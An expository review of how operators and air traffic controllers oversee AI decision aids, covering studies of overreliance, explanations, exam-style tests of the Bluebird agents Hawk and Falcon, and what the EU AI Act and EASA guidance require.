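An operator who knows less about the process can still get good results by following good advice. The loss of awareness matters when the advice is wrong or stops, and the formaldehyde experiments could not show how people cope with that. Abbas and colleagues treated the system's recommendations as optimal in the tests, so following them closely counted as good performance.

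A simple formula shows what this leaves out. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of right ones a person accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones they accept. If $r$ is the chance of finding the right action after rejecting a recommendation, the share of right decisions is

$$p\,[a + (1-a)\,r] + (1-p)(1-b)\,r$$

Overreliance means a high value of $b$. When all the advice is right, $p$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so someone who would accept any wrong advice scores as well as someone who would reject all of it.

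Overreliance is hard to detect from overall accuracy, even when some advice is wrong. Suppose 90% of recommendations are right, people accept 95% of those, and people who reject a recommendation decide correctly 70% of the time ($r = 0.7$). A person who accepts every wrong recommendation then makes 89% of decisions correctly, while someone who accepts only half of the wrong ones makes 92% correctly. A small study could easily miss this 3.5-point difference, although in a plant the extra errors might be the ones that damage a reactor. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

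### One sentence about a weakness

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the AI errs. In two experiments, participants supervised a changing process with AI support. One group learned about a specific weakness of the system, namely where it could make errors, and another used the same system without this information. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group with no AI support.

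People who knew about the weakness performed better than those who did not, particularly when the AI made an error. In the second experiment, people generally performed better with AI support than without it. Knowing about the weakness made no difference to trust once people had used the system.

The warning probably helped because people could use it to decide which recommendations to check. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and an operator has time to check 20, checking at random catches two of the errors on average. An operator who knows that all the errors occur in 20 recognisable situations can check those 20 and catch all ten.

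Explaining each action doesn't help operators in the same way as telling them when the system is likely to be wrong. Reading 100 explanations for ten seconds each takes nearly 17 minutes, and the explanation of a wrong action may look just like that of a right one. In the invented cooling plant, the operator would have known when to doubt the setpoint from a note that the outdoor sensor reads high on sunny afternoons, but not from the attribution. The advantage of such a note is an inference, because no group in Rieger and colleagues' experiment received an explanation of each action.

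The result for trust is less surprising given that general trust ratings can miss a change limited to one situation. People may have trusted the system less in the situation they were warned about but just as much overall.

Such a warning only works if somebody knows the weakness. Developers could sometimes write one before the equipment runs. For example, a note that the home-battery controller had learned only from winter data would have given someone a reason to check its rule in April. Other faults are unknown until they happen. If the warning covers eight of the ten errors, an operator who checks only for those will miss the other two, so developers should present it as a list of known problems and add new ones as they appear.

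### Correct advice with a wrong reason

An explanation can also do harm when the recommendation is good. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people made decisions with the help of an AI system that explained its advice. The paper reports that wrong explanations of correct advice led people to infer flawed ways of reasoning about the task. People and AI performed worse together, and the participants afterwards knew less about how to do the task.

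An example from the invented cooling plant shows how this could happen to an operator. On a hot, busy day, the controller correctly lowers the water setpoint to 8.4 °C, but a faulty explanation attributes this entirely to the number of people in the building. The building stays comfortable, so the operator has no reason to doubt the explanation. Later, the controller is off, it is 35 °C outside and the building is half full. The operator leaves the setpoint at 10 °C because the building isn't busy, although the rule would have given 9 °C.

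The results of the advice were good, so checking them would not reveal this error. Finding it would require a test like the one for the office's occupancy sensor, but changing the outdoor temperature to see whether the setpoint moves.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (*Imperfections of XAI*, 2025) also found, in a study with 136 participants, that imperfect explanations affected people's reliance on the AI and the joint performance of person and AI. Cognitive style influenced how people made decisions with different forms of explanation, so the same flawed explanation might mislead one operator and not another.

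These effects matter more for operators than for people who use an AI system once. Plants rely on operators to take over when a controller fails. After months of reading wrong explanations, an operator may understand the process less well at that point than they did before, or than they would have with no explanations.

### How better explanations can leave trust in the wrong place

One participant in the formaldehyde study ignored the AI system, used the ordinary procedures and failed, but then gave the system a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues think this person believed that following the advice would have worked better. The trust rating came after the tests, so it may reflect what the person learned from failing rather than the attitude that guided their actions. More generally, people who reacted faster reported more trust, but the timing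 of the rating again makes it unclear whether trust made them quicker or success made them more trusting.

Explanations can also make operators either less or more likely to accept wrong advice. They can expose an error, but they can also make the system look competent, so that operators check it less. They may even leave operators feeling that the system shares responsibility for the decision. For example, an operator might accept 50 of 100 wrong recommendations when given no explanations. If explanations expose the error in 15 of those 50, the operator accepts only 35. But if the explanations also make the operator more trusting, and they accept 20 others that they would otherwise have caught, the total rises to 55.

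In that case, the explanations were useful 15 times and the operator still made more mistakes. Researchers who reported only the total number of mistakes would find a small change and might conclude that explanations hardly matter. To separate the two effects, they would need to record how often people check the advice and how often checking reveals an error. Designers could then keep the part of the explanations that exposes errors and counter the added trust, for instance by showing how often the system has been wrong in similar situations.

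Trust ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a design. A developer who used them would reject the warning that Rieger and colleagues tested in favor of the conversations that left loan assessors relying too much on AI advice.

### From students to experienced operators

Most participants in the formaldehyde experiments had never run a plant. The AI system helped partly by replacing a long procedure with a few steps, which is useful to someone who has just learned the procedure in a 45-minute training session. An operator who already knows the steps well saves less time. Experienced operators may also be better at predicting what an action will do, even if they spend the test looking at the suggestion box.

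The evidence on experience is mixed. Among six members of the AI group whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one most familiar with the industry preferred the ordinary procedures, and the one least familiar followed the AI system. Across the participants, however, those more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more and rated its benefits higher. Presumably nearly all of this familiarity was at a student's level, so we can infer little from either pattern about someone with 20 years on shift.

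In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested people on tasks from their own jobs and found that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image behind an AI's judgement, improved performance in factory work and in medicine. The benefit may not carry over to process control, because an operator cannot check a recommended nitrogen flow as quickly as someone inspecting an image can look at the highlighted spot and see whether anything is there.

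The experiments' short length is as much of a problem as their choice of participants. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies from an earlier review and reports that participants typically attended a single session with no practice, made a median of 30 decisions and mostly got no feedback. Without feedback, people cannot learn which advice to trust, however good the explanations are.

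Each participant in the formaldehyde tests faced only three faults. Even if one recommendation in ten had been wrong, 73% of participants would have seen no error. Operators in a real plant do get feedback, but slowly. If serious upsets happen once a month, it takes two and a half years to experience 30 of them. Overreliance may grow during that time as the system keeps being right, and a session of an hour or two cannot show this.

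Short experiments with students are much better evidence of how a display can fail than of the size of any benefit, or of how much trust operators will have after a year. If chemical engineering students with nothing else to do cannot keep up with a changing recommendation during an alarm flood, designers should not assume that a busy operator can.

Amazu and colleagues (2024) suggest that plants could use their experimental design in drills and training. Experiments run this way would include experienced operators and could continue for years. Trainers could include some wrong recommendations, record which operators notice them, and explain the errors afterwards so that nobody returns to the control room misinformed.

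## Air traffic controllers judging automated agents

Air traffic controllers already train and take exams in simulators, so experienced professionals can judge an automated agent there before it handles real traffic. In this field, "controller" means the person and "agent" means the software.

A controller looks after the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and issues clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) apart vertically. Each aircraft must also leave the sector at a height agreed with the neighbouring sector. Current tools predict flight paths and flag likely conflicts, but leave the controller to resolve them (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). In September 2026 the US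 aviation regulator began an $875 million push to use AI to make the airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It develops agents that might one day propose clearances and tests them in a detailed simulation of British airspace.

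Its agent Hawk follows rules that the developers took from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising height. Hawk chooses one clearance at a time and does not plan further ahead.

Falcon is an optimiser that describes each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, generates many variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and searches further around the best ones. For an aircraft entering the sector, it first looks for the most efficient route and finds the aircraft in the way. It then finds the aircraft that would be in the way of those, and so on, then optimises the whole group together.

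Neither agent is a learned policy, but the findings still matter for learned policies because controllers had to judge both agents from their behaviour and a display, as they would with a neural network. Like learned policies, Falcon also does whatever scores well, whether or not a controller would do it. Kent, De Ath and colleagues write in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) that optimisers often produce routes that look erratic to controllers, and that reinforcement learning agents often make constant small corrections, which would overload pilots.

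A learned policy would be harder to explain in this way, though. Hawk's rules identify the aircraft that influenced a decision, but developers would have to estimate this for a neural network, and the estimate might not reflect how the network actually reached its decision. A policy that produces only its next move, like the one at the butadiene column, also has no plan to display.

### What controllers noticed on the screen

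In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched both agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the "relevant aircraft", those that constrain what a selected aircraft can do. It also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The researchers chose these features after talking to controllers, who think about traffic in the same terms.

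Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not say how many controllers took part or how many made each comment, and nobody watched the agents without the display. The comments can therefore show how controllers reason about an agent, but not how much the display helps.

In one exercise, Hawk marked an aircraft the controllers called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed because the other aircraft was only 12 knots faster, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so if the aircraft started 10 miles apart and took 15 minutes to cross the sector, they would still be 7 miles apart when they left it. The display was useful here because it exposed a wrong reason. A developer could use the comment to make Hawk consider how long the faster aircraft would need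 to get too close, as well as whether it is faster.

Another case was harder to diagnose. Controllers sometimes steer an aircraft by giving it headings, which they call vectoring, and then let it resume its own navigation once the traffic has passed. Hawk kept vectoring an aircraft called AKK8 after the controllers thought it could resume its own navigation. They called this over-controlling and said they could not understand it. Being shown the relevant aircraft did not help, because they wanted to know why Hawk had *not* issued a clearance. Operators would have had the same difficulty with the idle heat and power unit in Darmstadt. Hawk's rules are readable, and someone reading them could presumably find the cause, but the controllers had only the screen.

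Falcon's display contained more of what a controller might want, but the controllers found it harder to read. If aircraft A is in the way of B, and moving B would bring it too close to C, Falcon may change all three routes. A controller who asks about A then has to understand a plan that includes C, even though C never comes near A. One controller saw "pluses and minuses" in both displays. Falcon also behaves in more complex ways than Hawk, so the study cannot separate the effect of the fuller display from that of the agent.

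Seeing what an agent was doing did not always make controllers trust it. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This loss of trust is reasonable if late planning is a real weakness, but the researchers did not test whether the doubts spread to things the agent did well. The controllers could not intervene, so their comments show their attitudes but not how much they would rely on the agents.

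### Taking the trainees' exam

Carvell and colleagues had instructors examine the two agents using the standards NATS applies to trainee controllers, which follow British regulations. Trainees on the five-month NATS basic course practise on about 30 simulator exercises. The agents' developers could use recreations of these exercises, but not the three 30-minute exercises kept for the exam.

An instructor watches each run, grades several competencies on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons for the grades. A certified assessor then weighs the reports and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agents' exam left out radio communication and personal qualities such as resilience after mistakes.

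| Agent and exam date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in everything to pass, so both agents failed. Falcon did well at coordination, which includes getting aircraft to their agreed exit heights, because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint. Hawk got higher marks than Falcon for controlling because Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques trainees learn.

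The failures in safety came even though the assessor credited both agents with keeping aircraft the required distance apart. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that stay safe even if the controller gives no further instructions and the flight does not go as predicted. For example, an aircraft at 30,000 feet has to climb to 34,000, past another at 32,000, and the two will come within 5 miles of each other in four minutes. If it climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will be 2,000 feet above the other by then. If it climbs at only 700, it will be 800 feet above, which is too close. A careful controller clears it to 31,000 feet and lets it continue climbing once the other aircraft has passed.

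A simulation that always used the expected climb rate would give both clearances a perfect score for separation. The assessor counted six cases where Hawk failed to ensure separation, plus one unsafe clearance. These judgments make the exam far more informative than the agents' record of keeping aircraft apart. Three exercises together last only 90 minutes, and if losses of separation occur at random, 90 minutes without one rules out only rates above about two an hour.

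Expert judgement has its own errors. To measure them, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically. They were about as consistent in marking agents as in marking people. If $r$ is the correlation between two instructors, a standard approximation for the reliability of the average mark from $k$ instructors is

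$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With three instructors, this comes to 0.81. An agent's grade should therefore depend on several instructors, especially when the decision is close.

The written reasons helped the developers. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their exit heights and that Hawk's plans seemed short-sighted. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft reached its exit height. The retest seems to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

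Bluebird's newer rule-based agent, Mallard, is designed to check for the kind of fault that the assessor found. According to Kent and colleagues, it simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost radio contact before issuing a clearance, and rejects plans that become unsafe. It also keeps aircraft to fixed lanes and chooses from tactics that controllers recognise, which should make its plans easier to understand than Falcon's. Mallard has been through only early tests and walkthroughs with controllers, so it has no exam results yet.

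### Heat maps of the alternatives

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared advice with and without an explanation. The participants were 11 experts, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions.

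Each participant used two displays. The plain one showed only the recommended routes and how close the aircraft would come to each other. The other added a heat map of the alternatives that the algorithm had tried, with green for changes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red for those that did not. A controller who would have turned an aircraft left instead of right could see whether the left turn would have kept the aircraft far enough apart. The map is a kind of counterfactual explanation, and controllers could also use it to find another solution.

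The researchers estimated workload from electrical brain activity by dividing theta-wave strength at the front of the head by alpha-wave strength further back. They estimated acceptance from the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the front of the head. Questionnaires covered the participants' willingness to use the tool and its expected effect on their work.

| Measure | With the heat map | p-value |
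|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Higher, but not significantly | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No clear difference | 0.620 |

This is weak evidence for the heat map. None of the four measures has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for testing four measures. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the workload measure, and most of the variation reflected differences between people. The study also does not show whether the heat map helped anyone reject bad advice.

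In interviews, experts ended up favouring the plain display because the heat map could clutter the screen and hide critical information, while students generally preferred the heat map. Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how the heat map affected willingness to use the tool, but they tested only 21 people and could easily have missed one. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic, when controllers have less time to study it.

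Controllers may not need an explanation for every piece of advice. According to Cartocci and colleagues' summary, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) found explanations particularly valuable when controllers disagreed with the advice or had to document a decision. Explanations were often unnecessary when the advice matched controllers' expectations.

### Advice in the controller's own style

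Developers could also reduce disagreement by making the advice resemble what the controller would have done, which researchers call strategic conformance. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment in which 16 professional controllers accepted such advice more often and responded to it faster. The matching advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers still rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project.

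The follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The first was that controllers are inconsistent. Each controller solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one definition, such as always passing behind the other aircraft. But only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time, so a replay of a controller's earlier solution could easily differ from what that controller wanted that day.

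The researchers next tested for distrust of automation by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from a machine. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so the test could show little about whether the source mattered. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

The trainees tried two versions of the display, one showing the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing them at every speed. They said the fuller version made the advice easier to understand, but they did not accept more recommendations with it. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

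The European project MAHALO tested style and explanation together, this time with machine-learned advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an experiment with 34 Italian and Swedish controllers, 32 of whom are included in the analysis. Each controller dealt with two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

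The personal advice imitated the individual controller. The group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimised advice came from a reinforcement learning agent that adjusted the settings of a conflict-avoidance formula without using controllers' preferences. The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. The second also showed a diagram of unsafe headings, and the third added text that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

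| Country and conflict | Distance intended by the optimised advice | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, second | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the level of explanation |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

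Controllers did not consistently favour personalised advice, perhaps because it did not match their own styles closely. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they inferred each person's habits from six solutions per conflict. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the intended distance in their personalised advice by an average of 1.62 miles, compared with 0.54 miles for the optimised advice. Because they changed the personalised advice so much more, it was a poor test of whether controllers prefer their own style.

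Adding explanations had no overall effect, though controllers tended to agree with the advice less. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations made it easier to see how far the advice was from the controller's preferred distance. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the half of controllers whose habits were closer to the optimised advice typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. The two halves can be compared on seven measures, at every level of explanation and in every conflict, which makes 84 tests, and about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, one in the opposite direction, so the pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

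If the suggestion is right, the explanations worked, because they helped controllers decide whether the advice suited them. They would have seemed to fail in an evaluation that counted only accepted recommendations.

### Does competence matter more than transparency?

Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent that is both transparent and safe if its work falls short of their professional standards. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues go further in MAHALO's guidelines (*Learning for Air Traffic Management*, 2023), saying that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. Explanations showed no effect in MAHALO or in the earlier study of 14 Swedish controllers, which seems to support their claim.

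But a controller first has to know that the system is doing the right thing. The earlier study told participants that every recommendation would solve the conflict, and MAHALO compared styles of advice rather than good advice with bad. Explanations add little when there are no serious errors to find. In Bluebird, controllers used the display to judge competence. They could have spotted the needless vectoring of AKK8 from the aircraft's movements, but they needed the list of relevant aircraft to see that Hawk was taking TomJet into account.

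An agent's competence should also be judged by the profession's shared standards rather than one controller's habits. Advice that copies personal habits could raise trust whether or not it is good, as could a forecast display edited to feature an operator's favourite variables. Shared standards separate preferences from real faults. One controller may prefer to keep aircraft 7 miles apart and another 10, and both distances are safe, but a clearance that depends on the expected climb rate is a fault. Shared methods also make handovers easier, since the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing.

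Even shared standards can hold back a good new method. Falcon lost marks partly because its solutions did not resemble taught techniques, and the exam cannot distinguish its unsafe solutions from those that were merely unfamiliar. Engineers reviewing the butadiene controller had the same problem telling the two apart.

The study of 14 Swedish controllers proposes introducing unfamiliar methods by starting with advice in the controller's own style and gradually changing it as trust grows. This could get controllers to use a system they would otherwise reject. It is also risky, because trust gained from seeing their own solutions is weak evidence that the later, different ones are good. Controllers should at least know when the advice starts to change and have fresh evidence that the new solutions work.

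It is therefore reasonable to conclude from what controllers said that competence matters more than transparency, but no experiment has shown this. Bluebird could test it with the January and August versions of Hawk, which differ in competence but work similarly. Controllers would supervise one version, with or without the display, and could overrule any clearance. If competence matters more, changing the version should affect how often they overrule Hawk more than adding the display does. Instructors could mark the clearances separately to show whether the display led controllers to overrule unsafe clearances or just those they would have issued differently.

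## What European law and aviation guidance ask for

Bluebird's researchers chose what to show controllers. Developers of some systems in the European Union will soon have less choice, because the AI Act sets minimum requirements for what the people supervising a system must be able to understand and do. Its strictest duties apply to the providers and deployers of systems classed as high-risk. The provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. The deployer uses the system, and operators work for the deployer. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

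### When a controller counts as high-risk

A controller can be high-risk as a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which here means digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to check for safety, such as some pressure equipment. Pulp, mining and chemicals are not on the infrastructure list, so the forecasts at the digester and the flotation plant, and a European copy of the butadiene controller, could be high-risk only under the product rules.

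*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, made the definition of a safety component more precise. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely to optimise performance or efficiency, without affecting safety, does not qualify, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its purpose. An energy-saving controller for a data centre's cooling is therefore probably a borderline case.

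The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from May, before the definition changed. There, the Commission counts a system used in infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a member state has formally identified the company using it as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local supplier. The Commission acknowledges in the general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that its reading is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

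A system stays on the list even if a person is in charge of it. According to the European Commission, human involvement can only help to show that the system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because its task is preparatory. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than preparatory work.

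The Commission's own examples are harder to reconcile. The AI Act Service Desk's online list, *Critical Infrastructure*, treats as high-risk software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability, but not software that predicts outages and warns the control centre, partly because the latter "only enriches the decision-making options" there. This comes close to treating human involvement as decisive after all. A better test, which the draft guidelines also mention, is whether a backup would prevent the harm if the software failed.

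### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, for all AI systems (loosened in July 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
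| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, only the first of these is in force. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A mill that let operators keep believing that a forecasting model doses the alkali would find it hard to show that it had taken even these measures.

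Systems already in use when the high-risk duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new data counts as a significant design change.

Providers also have few official standards to follow. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows them, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

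### What providers and deployers must do

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions known to affect that accuracy and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output.

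Under Article 14, the provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect abnormal behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also check that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

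None of these articles gives operators a personal right to an explanation. Article 86 does give people affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it excludes critical infrastructure, so neither an operator nor a household that lost power after the operator followed bad advice could use it.

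### Two readings of "interpret the output"

The Act does not define "interpret". On a narrow reading, operators must understand what an output means. A digester operator who sees a forecast Kappa of 31 would need to know that this is a prediction, not a target, how far off such predictions usually are, and that the model changes nothing in the plant. On a wider reading, the operator would also need to know why the model predicted 31.

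The wording of Article 13 favours the narrow reading. It lists information for interpreting the output separately from the system's ability to explain its output, which would be odd if the two were the same. Article 86 also uses "explanation" for the reasons behind a decision.

The wider reading also has support. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which machine-learning researchers would take to include feature attribution. According to recital 72, in the Act's introductory text, transparency should let deployers understand how a system works. An operator who must detect abnormal behaviour may also need to know which readings the system used.

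The narrow reading is the safer account of what every high-risk system must offer, but a system must also give reasons where operators cannot do their job without them. Giving reasons does not guarantee even the narrow kind of understanding. A provider could add an attribution chart to satisfy the wider reading, and operators could still misinterpret the output. Most digester operators misunderstood what their model did even with its importance weights on the screen.

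### What aviation guidance adds

Air traffic control is not on the Act's infrastructure list. Instead, under the Act, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union extended this duty to more parts of aviation law in July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about explanations. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA treats explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, which is closer to the wider reading. But it first asks developers to decide how much explanation the user needs for each output.

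An explanation should contain what the user needs to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and its timing should depend on the urgency. Users should be able to ask for more, and developers should check that the explanation is valid. A controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft might therefore see only the conflict and the proposed heading, and study a heat map of the alternatives after the shift. This fits the experiments in which controllers wanted explanations mainly when they disagreed with the advice.

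The paper is non-binding guidance. EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Until it adopts them, developers can use the paper only to anticipate what the agency will require.

### GridOptions: several plans for a crowded line

The work of electricity grid control rooms falls much closer to the Act's list. An overloaded transmission line can start a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. GridOptions, a tool used in a transmission company's control room, proposes ways to prevent such congestion up to 24 hours ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision tools in such a room.

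The tool searches for plans instead of learning a policy. It keeps a set of plans that differ in kind and in how they balance grid security against complexity. Operators compare the advantages and disadvantages of each plan, choose one and carry it out themselves.

Suppose a line will be overloaded this evening, and the tool offers three invented plans. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 percentage points, a plan with a forecast loading of $L$ per cent has this chance of overloading the line:

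$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{100 - L}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Plan | Switching actions | Forecast loading | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 98% | 31% |
| B | 2 | 94% | 7% |
| C | 4 | 91% | 1% |

Without the last column, all three plans appear to solve the problem, and A looks best because it is the simplest. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability. Even on the narrow reading, operators can hardly interpret "98%" correctly without knowing how wrong it might be. They also need to know which parts of the grid and which kinds of action the tool considers. The first version was deliberately limited in both, so there may be better plans than the ones it shows.

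Operators might ask why a plan would relieve the line. The explanation is how power flows through the grid, which they can check with the simulation tools they already have. They might also ask why their own preferred plan is missing. It may have been tried in the search and performed worse, or it may involve an action outside the tool's range. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison, which they cannot yet do. This would answer the second question better than explaining how the search algorithm works.

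GridOptions could be classified either way under the Act, because it exists to prevent congestion, which can lead to blackouts, but operators can still look for remedies without it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say they still have to carry out a full risk assessment under the Act as a first step. As an existing system, GridOptions might be exempt from the duties at first, but the extensions they propose, such as a larger area and more kinds of action, could count as a significant change of design.

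A provider could prove some things about such a tool fairly easily. Operators carry out only one plan at a time, but the provider could simulate all the others with the weather and demand that actually occurred. If the risk figures are right, about 7 in 100 plans like B should overload the line. For a plan with a claimed risk of 1%, the provider would need about 300 independent cases without an overload to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence. The provider could also ask operators what a plan would do and what the tool leaves out, and count the correct answers.

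Proving that operators will not rely on the tool too much is harder. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that offering evidence for and against several options reduces both overreliance and underreliance, but they report no measurements. A busy operator could still take the first plan every time. Given the evidence of overreliance in other settings, a provider would need to run a trial that includes some flawed plans.

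### Where limits, training and an off switch are enough

Providers can meet many of the Act's duties without explaining the model.

| Duty | What could meet it | Is an explanation of the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Override or stop the system | Manual control, an off switch and practice in using both | No |
| Know its limits | Test results and a list of known weaknesses | Usually not |
| Stay aware of overreliance | Training that includes wrong recommendations | No |
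| Interpret the output | Units, scope and uncertainty | Only on the wider reading |
| Detect abnormal behaviour | Alarms, comparison with the old rules and tests with altered inputs | Sometimes |

An off switch meets the duty only if stopping is safe. Switching off GridOptions leaves the congestion in place, so operators need enough practice to find a remedy themselves. Hard limits can prevent harm, but they do not help anyone interpret the output.

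The duty to detect abnormal behaviour is the best reason to explain the model. A wrong reading, such as the one from the sensor in the sun at the hypothetical cooling plant, can shift a setpoint without breaking any limit, and an operator who does not know that anything is wrong has no reason to use the off switch. An attribution that showed the reading could prompt an engineer to check the sensor, although a display comparing the reading with one from a nearby weather station would do so more directly.

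Someone would have to investigate the reward, the forecasts and the model to explain a pattern like the idle heat and power unit in Darmstadt, but the Act does not require that person to be the operator on shift. Deployers can give operators a short account of what an output means and leave the slower search for causes to engineers with access to the logs. Deployers may need to keep those logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because an engineer investigating odd behaviour in December would otherwise have no record of the previous winter.
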